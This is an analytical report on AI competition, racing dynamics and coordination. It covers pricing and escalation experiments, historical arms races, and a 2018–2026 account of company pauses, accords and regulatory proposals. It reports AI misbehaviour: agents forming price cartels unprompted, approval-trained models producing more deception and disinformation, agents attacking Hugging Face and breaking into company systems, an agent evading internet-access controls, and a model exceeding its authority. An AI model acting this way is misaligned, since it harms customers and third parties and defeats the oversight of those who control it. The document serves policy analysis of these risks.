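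Evidence from real markets is still limited. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and others, who found that pricing algorithms raised firms' margins only where all local competitors used them. That fits the finding that similar agents sustain high prices more easily. Airlines such as Delta now use generative AI to help set fares, but this is too recent for researchers to know whether it has raised fares.

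### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Owners can also train their agents to win, and the training may reward dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. They then trained the models on the versions that the audience preferred, and compared them with the originals:

| Competition | Gain in performance | Increase in harmful content |
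|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The harmful content increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is a small-scale version of the process Christiano described, in which training keeps whatever scores well. A single company could also find it hard to give up deception that grows faster than sales, since it would lose customers to its rivals by being honest.

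The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, and the customers and voters were also language models. Real customers can return a product, warn others or sue, so deception should help sellers less in repeated sales than it did in these contests. Those safeguards are weaker in elections, where voters may learn of a lie only after they have voted. El and Zou's results are good evidence that training for approval can increase deception, but the percentages don't predict how much it would increase in a real market.

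### Escalation in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight agents run imaginary countries. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The agents tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Newer models have also escalated simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the rival back down, and no model chose to surrender or give way.

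Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and offered increasingly severe military options, so they don't show how often AI advisers would lead a country into such a crisis. Agents may also treat a game as fiction, where nobody really dies. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Theorists expect states to do the same when they think a rival is about to gain a decisive lead.

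### From present agents to human-level systems

An agent trained on human text may be copying what people have written about a situation. Keppo and colleagues point out that language models were probably trained on textbook accounts of how firms keep prices high. Stories about nuclear crises may likewise teach them that leaders escalate. Agents that learned mainly from their own experience might find different strategies, and these experiments can't show whether those strategies would be more or less cooperative.

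Most of the experiments also use copies of a few models, often with identical instructions. If a handful of companies supply most human-level systems, real AI populations could likewise consist largely of copies of a few models. But their owners would give them different jobs, data and memories, and the pricing results show that some of these differences matter a lot.

Short experiments can miss what happens later. In one of the tests by Bichler and colleagues, an agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds while a simpler algorithm undercut it. The agent then stopped doing so, and both prices fell. Researchers who stopped after 100 rounds would have recorded a high price. The simulation by Willis and colleagues ran for thousands of generations, but its users could choose only among programs that the models had already written, whereas developers of human-level systems would keep producing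 new types.

A prompt can also encourage collusion without asking for it. In the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used a chat channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices. Nobody had told them to collude, but their only goal was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session", and the prompt described them as pure execution algorithms. An agent given no other duty may reasonably infer that laws and customers don't matter in the game. When Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid collusion, the instruction affected their behaviour. But an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction unless the law requires it.

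Current agents also don't own what they earn. If one loses a market or exhausts a fishery, its owner can switch it off, change its instructions and start again. Human-level systems with property or a long future might be more willing to keep agreements with each other, or to resist an owner who tried to replace them.

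## What earlier technology races show

People and AI agents in experiments lose little by racing recklessly. Governments and companies in earlier technology races had far more at stake, and historians know how those races turned out. The atomic bomb, the missile gap, biological weapons and commercial aircraft are useful comparisons. The important factors in each case are how close the rival really was, what each side knew, who bore the risk, and what made restraint possible or impossible.

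### The atomic bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb effort, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. He had seen no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. Germany decided that month against a full bomb project. Its armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of its national output in 1944.

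The Americans discovered their mistake slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any real doubt remained. If he thought a German monopoly on the bomb would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary American project, he would have continued until the chance of a German bomb fell to about 1 per cent. Spies can't easily show that the chance is that low merely by failing to find a project. But this reasoning leaves out the danger of bringing nuclear weapons into the world.

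In November 1944 Allied investigators captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the investigators' scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who years later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time he wanted further confirmation, and Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had doubts until the spring of 1945. The project continued after Germany surrendered that May. It tested a bomb in July and supplied the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

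By then the project had other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined to deter Hitler, recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year. He writes that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others, he says, feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide how to use it. Rotblat published this account about forty years later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that he left on principle is too simple.

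The scientists also had to judge a risk to everyone on Earth. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces a famous claim to a 1959 magazine article, which reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, denied that there was ever such a probability. He called ignition impossible because the air would lose energy faster than fusion could release it. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, but wanted more work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

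A few physicists settled in secret whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a question that concerned everyone. They correctly concluded that it would not, and could be fairly confident because they understood the relevant physics. *Are you really in a race?* lists the fear of ignition among Germany's reasons for stopping its bomb program, whereas Nautilus attributes the decision to doubts about finishing in time.

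*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 with the help of secrets stolen from the Americans. Nobody can know what would have happened without the American project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The case for continuing was much weaker in 1944.

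### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the period, repeats the journalist Joseph Alsop's forecast that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 missiles and the United States 70. The US government's forecasts, recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), were lower but still much too high. By September 1961 new evidence had forced the government to reduce them sharply, as shown in the US State Department's intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). *Of myths and missiles*, by the historian Dwayne Day, gives the true number as four.

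| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Alsop's forecast | 1,000 |
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

Many retellings follow the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear planner, in attributing the figure of four to the 1961 estimate. The estimate gives only a range of 10 to 25 launchers.

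Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the error on Soviet secrecy and boasting, scarce intelligence and biased analysis. While American spy planes had not yet photographed the whole Soviet Union, Air Force analysts could argue that the missing missiles were in the areas not photographed. The Air Force also wanted more missiles of its own. Politicians had reasons to believe the high figures too. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* judges that he consistently misrepresented the trend. He received an intelligence briefing that July, but Day points out that the evidence was still uncertain enough that he could legitimately side with the Air Force.

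The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but in about 1958 his government decided to deploy only a few of its clumsy first ICBMs while it developed better ones. The bluff hid Soviet weakness but helped provoke the United States into starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. People in both countries bore the risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

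By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. This gave them a sounder basis for deciding what to buy. In some models of the AI race, by contrast, learning a rival's position makes developers more reckless because the rival may be close behind. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built up its own force. Satellites later made restraint easier, because each country could count the other's silos from space when they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972.

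### Biological weapons

In the same year, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It created no inspectorate. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. It could do without them because it had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons had little military value. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The American programme they feared no longer existed, but the Americans had no convincing way to prove it.

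Satellites were less useful for monitoring biological weapons than for monitoring missiles, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. Inspections might have reassured Soviet leaders about the United States or exposed the Soviet programme sooner, though the Soviets might also have cheated more carefully. Governments later negotiated over adding inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets.

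Verifying an agreement to pause AI development would combine the problems of nuclear and biological arms control. Large data centres are visible, much as missile silos are, but research on better algorithms is as hard to judge from outside as the work of a biological laboratory.

### Commercial aircraft

Hendrycks pointed out that flying has become far safer even though aircraft makers have competed for customers for about a century. These manufacturers knew a good deal about one another because they could examine the aircraft airlines were flying.

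Being first did not guarantee success. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, and Britain grounded the rest. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue and published what they found, so other manufacturers could avoid the same mistake. Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, far outsold the Comet.

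Passengers and crew, the industry's own customers and workers, bore most of the risk of flying, so a crash cost a manufacturer sales. Every new design also needed a regulator's approval, so a company couldn't gain an advantage by skipping the required tests. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American crews report mistakes before they cause accidents. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules, and the accident rate continued to fall as price competition grew.

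Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this arrangement can fail. Boeing designed it to compete with a new Airbus model, and the American regulator left much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. Regulators around the world then grounded the type until Boeing had changed it. AI developers could learn from ordinary failures in the same way, but not from a failure that left nobody to investigate it, which is the kind the race models are mostly about.

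### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran the bomb, missile and biological programmes, so a president or a party leader could end one with an order, as Nixon did, but private companies lead AI development. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a definition of an arms race as annual growth in defence spending of more than 10 per cent, rather than the usual 4 to 5 per cent, and finds that AI does not qualify. That is a fair objection to calling AI development an arms race, but defence budgets leave out most of what companies spend to build leading models.

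AI also earns money long before it reaches human level. An unfinished bomb had no customers to lose if work stopped, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers within weeks. Those customers also give the company a reason to prevent failures that would harm them, as in aviation. The AI race may have no clear endpoint, and Lawfare contrasts it with the space race, which ended with the Moon landing.

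AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons were. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949, whereas a thief who steals an AI model can run it as soon as enough chips are available. According to Lawfare, AI capabilities are likely to spread even faster than earlier weapons did. If so, the winner's advantage would be shorter, and a ban would be harder to maintain once a dangerous model existed.

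False alarms about AI might last longer than the missile gap did. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that people could follow earlier races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. AI has no such unit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the engineer Missy Cummings warns that a country could fake an AI advance and lead others to spend heavily on matching something that may not be achievable. This danger mainly concerns secret systems, because outsiders can test a released model.

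The danger from AI is also harder to calculate. Bethe could use well-understood physics to rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI system more capable than its makers would do.

The most basic difference from earlier races is that AI may itself take part in the competition. Missiles have no aims, and people decided at every stage whether to build more. Human-level systems might design their successors, inspect rivals or negotiate treaties. Aviation resembles the period after human-level AI more than the weapons races do, because its competition has no end and it always needs supervision. But aircraft don't copy themselves, and a new design takes years to develop, so regulators have time to examine it.

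### The races that history leaves out

These cases are famous partly because somebody made a dramatic mistake, so they can't show how often fears of a rival are wrong. *Are you really in a race?* selects races in which someone misjudged a rival, including an earlier "bomber gap" in which the United States built more than 2,500 bombers while the Soviet Union had only 30 of the long-range type that most worried the Americans. It also acknowledges errors in the other direction. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade, but it took four years. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States underestimated Soviet missile and bomber deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which it feared a missile gap. An official who learned from the missile gap alone to discount Soviet strength would have been wrong for much of the following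 decade.

Races that never began are even harder to count. The Allies feared a German bomb, so they sought out and captured German scientists and papers, which is how historians know that Germany held back from building one in 1942. Sweden studied nuclear weapons after the war and had abandoned the idea by the end of the 1960s, but its decision gets far less attention than the Manhattan Project. If two governments each considered a dangerous technology and dropped it, there may be no crisis, budget or memoir from which historians could learn of the choice. The historical record therefore leaves out some of the best outcomes, and it cannot include the worst, human extinction, because no one would be left to write it.

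## How companies and governments have behaved, 2018 to December 2026

AI companies have made written promises about their rivals since 2018, and in 2026 two of them halted work on new systems for weeks at a time. These decisions test the race models more directly than games or historical cases can, because the people making them had revenue to lose.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any careful project with good aims that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that kept this promise would have no enmity, meaning it would never give up safety to win. But OpenAI kept the right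 to decide which rivals were careful and how close they were. Anthropic's models have since led public rankings several times, and OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. The clause let OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. A company that used this clause would act like the developers in Han and colleagues' model that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Such copying helps deter carelessness in a long race but not in a short one.

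In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would therefore seldom have to pause, since the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks.

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sceptical of slowing AI development at all. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January.

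By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post by Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will refuse. The criticism is fair if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are in a stag hunt, such promises give each company the assurance it needs to slow down, provided it can check that the others are keeping theirs.

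### The July statement and the summer pauses

In July, more than a thousand of the companies' employees (1,171 at one count) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of checking did not exist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a senior executive of Google DeepMind.

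The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi points out that most of them wanted AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents did, and feared only much faster progress. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on, and cooperation in a stag hunt depends on that kind of confidence.

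In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic also had accidents. Shah writes in *Le directeur général d'Anthropic exhorte les entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA à ralentir* that some Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed another break-in in September. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

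Companies had reason to make these pauses even if they cared little about the rest of the world. Agents that break into other people's computers expose their maker to lawsuits and investigations. Liability works best when the maker can pay for the damage, as has been the case so far. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies stop after an accident, but weak evidence that they would stop for a danger that had not yet caused one.

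### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei reversed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

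He still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. But he wrote that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting is worthwhile only because safety research advances in the meantime.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees.
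2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Infobae also notes that this lets other people watch what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

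Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to manage the pace of frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, said the essay pointed in the right direction, according to Reuters' *Comment les acteurs majeurs de l'IA et les gouvernements du monde entier*. The replies committed the companies to little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Some OpenAI executives had gone a little further, Shah reports, and wanted the leading laboratories to be ready to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if necessary.

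Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as seeing a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This sounds more like a stag hunt, since assurance would change nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma. If the companies mean what they say, verification could help them a good deal. But they may be asking for assurance as a polite way of refusing to slow down.

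Martin adds that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the essay. Altman had said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI paused again within days. It said that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused the rest of the training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably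 stayed within its authority in internal tests.

Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

It is hard to tell from outside how much the pause set OpenAI back. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. OpenAI might have ranked first without the pause, or the pause might mostly have delayed work that it could catch up on later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems a bigger setback because customers were due to get it within weeks, but a model that oversteps its instructions would also have been a poor product.

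### Governments between refusal and oversight

President Trump rejected a slowdown, which Alliancy's *La course mondiale à l’IA défie les tentatives de régulation* attributes to a fear that it would benefit China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times also objected, and accused Amodei of wanting to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge had some basis, because Amodei wanted to negotiate with China while keeping the controls that deny it advanced chips. Those controls may also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

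Alliancy reports that on 21 September about twenty heads of state and government called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and transparent safety protocols. None of them could do much about the pace of the race unless the United States or China agreed.

After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese side the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, which is one of the ways Rendall and colleagues fear a war could start. It does not restrict either country's AI development or include any means of verification.

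On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers of control:

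- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The signers added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Gan objects to the accord because it sets no limit on speed. But it brings every large American developer under some outside scrutiny, including companies that had not promised this before. The government refused to slow the industry but accepted within three weeks that outsiders should inspect it.

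### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

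UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the pause to shift engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others were following. Staff had fixed over 18,000 security problems in internal systems and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. KultureGeek's *Claude : Anthropic reporte son prochain modèle et veut un cadre légal* (2026) confirms the moves and adds that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

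Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rankings support this, since a typical stay at the top lasts only about seven weeks. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay set Anthropic back as much as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

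The table sets the four training pauses side by side, with the products that the same company released during or soon after each one.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Reason | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Followed the Hugging Face attack | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
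| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | Followed break-ins by its own models | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No end date given | An agent evaded internet controls | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment, with no incident | Smaller research; Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November |

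No public evidence suggests that a rival slowed down in response to any of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site and not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

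In Gan's model, when one laboratory holds back, its rivals do too, but by much less. This can't be tested against the record, because releases in October and November came from training that began months earlier. If Google or OpenAI cut its capability research in December, outsiders would not see the effect until well into 2027.

Companies have paused alone, although in a simple prisoner's dilemma they never should. One explanation is that they now think the hazard is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down for a while if the hazard is above a certain level, even if its rival never does. Another explanation is that the pauses served the companies' own interests. Anthropic's delay protects its weights, and a stolen model would give a competitor years of work it hadn't done. Either explanation fits pauses of a few weeks. No company has tried pausing for a year, which would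 be much harder to explain by self-interest.

### Two proposals on one day

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported the delay and outlined a federal law. Amodei still thought that stopping AI altogether was infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer expected voluntary measures to be enough. UA.News describes his five principles. Companies would assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A waiting period would restrain AI systems from building their successors, and a regulator would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching safeguards.

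The waiting period is the most original of the five. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be largely exempt. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment.

An invented example shows how the rule would work. Suppose the next model needs research that takes 120 days with the help of existing models, and the newest model would speed up that research by the factor in the first column. The other columns give the number of days until the research is done:

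| Speed-up from the newest model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 4 times | 30 | 41 | 75 | 98 |

A 90-day wait adds 15 per cent to the schedule when AI helps only a little, but makes the schedule more than three times as long when AI speeds up research fourfold. The wait therefore slows development most when development would otherwise accelerate most, and Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Safety researchers could use the new model at once, so their work would also gain on capability research during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait has much less effect, and would still allow a new generation about every six weeks if AI sped up research fourfold.

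The exemption for safety work is the weak point. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

OpenAI published its call for limits a few hours later. It proposed standards that would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, even if the systems are perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

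OpenAI suggested basing a threshold on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is e raised to the power of minus the average of ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

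Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the drawbacks of basing thresholds on perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's systems could therefore become much more capable in practice without their perplexity falling far enough to cross a threshold. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

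Both proposals would let capability rise only as safeguards improve, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing. The proposals differ on enforcement. Amodei wants a law and an agency that can stop a company. OpenAI would rely on shared standards and doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Because companies rewrote several of their own promises during the year, Amodei's version looks more likely to hold, if Congress can pass it.

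### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Many critics think that safety is a pretext. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He said the company used fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the concern of Anthropic's leaders was real. He also reported the opposite complaint from the commentator Liron Shapira, who thought the staff were sincere and therefore hypocritical, because they were building the thing they feared.

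The second essay revived the charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had thought at length about how to control AI but had ignored how to control the officials with the power to shut it down. He also said that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. UA.News reports that after a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The dispute was partly about whether federal rules would override state laws.

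The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts that this is regulatory capture, which usually happens over years and behind closed doors. Parts of the proposal would also hurt Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies which obey a federal law should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally ask for federal law to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that obey it from liability.

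Who gains commercially from a rule depends on its form. If a law made every developer work at half speed, a follower four months behind would need eight months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage would last twice as long. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would shorten that advantage, because the leader would have to wait while followers caught up. Le Pogam's objection is strongest against licensing and audits if they apply to small companies too. Even a rule that helped the leader might reduce the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita's account, firms ask for regulation because it relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety, whether their motives are selfish or good.

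Antitrust law creates a different problem because it generally forbids American competitors to agree to limit output, which raises prices for customers. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models would look much like that. Amodei calls some forms of coordination legally challenging, and Infobae reports that he wants the government to grant an exemption so that competitors can discuss them. Concern about collusion is reasonable for AI too, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can cooperate by taking turns at risky development, which benefits them and endangers everyone else. A government that granted an exemption would need to know whether the firms were agreeing to delay risky development or to take turns at it.

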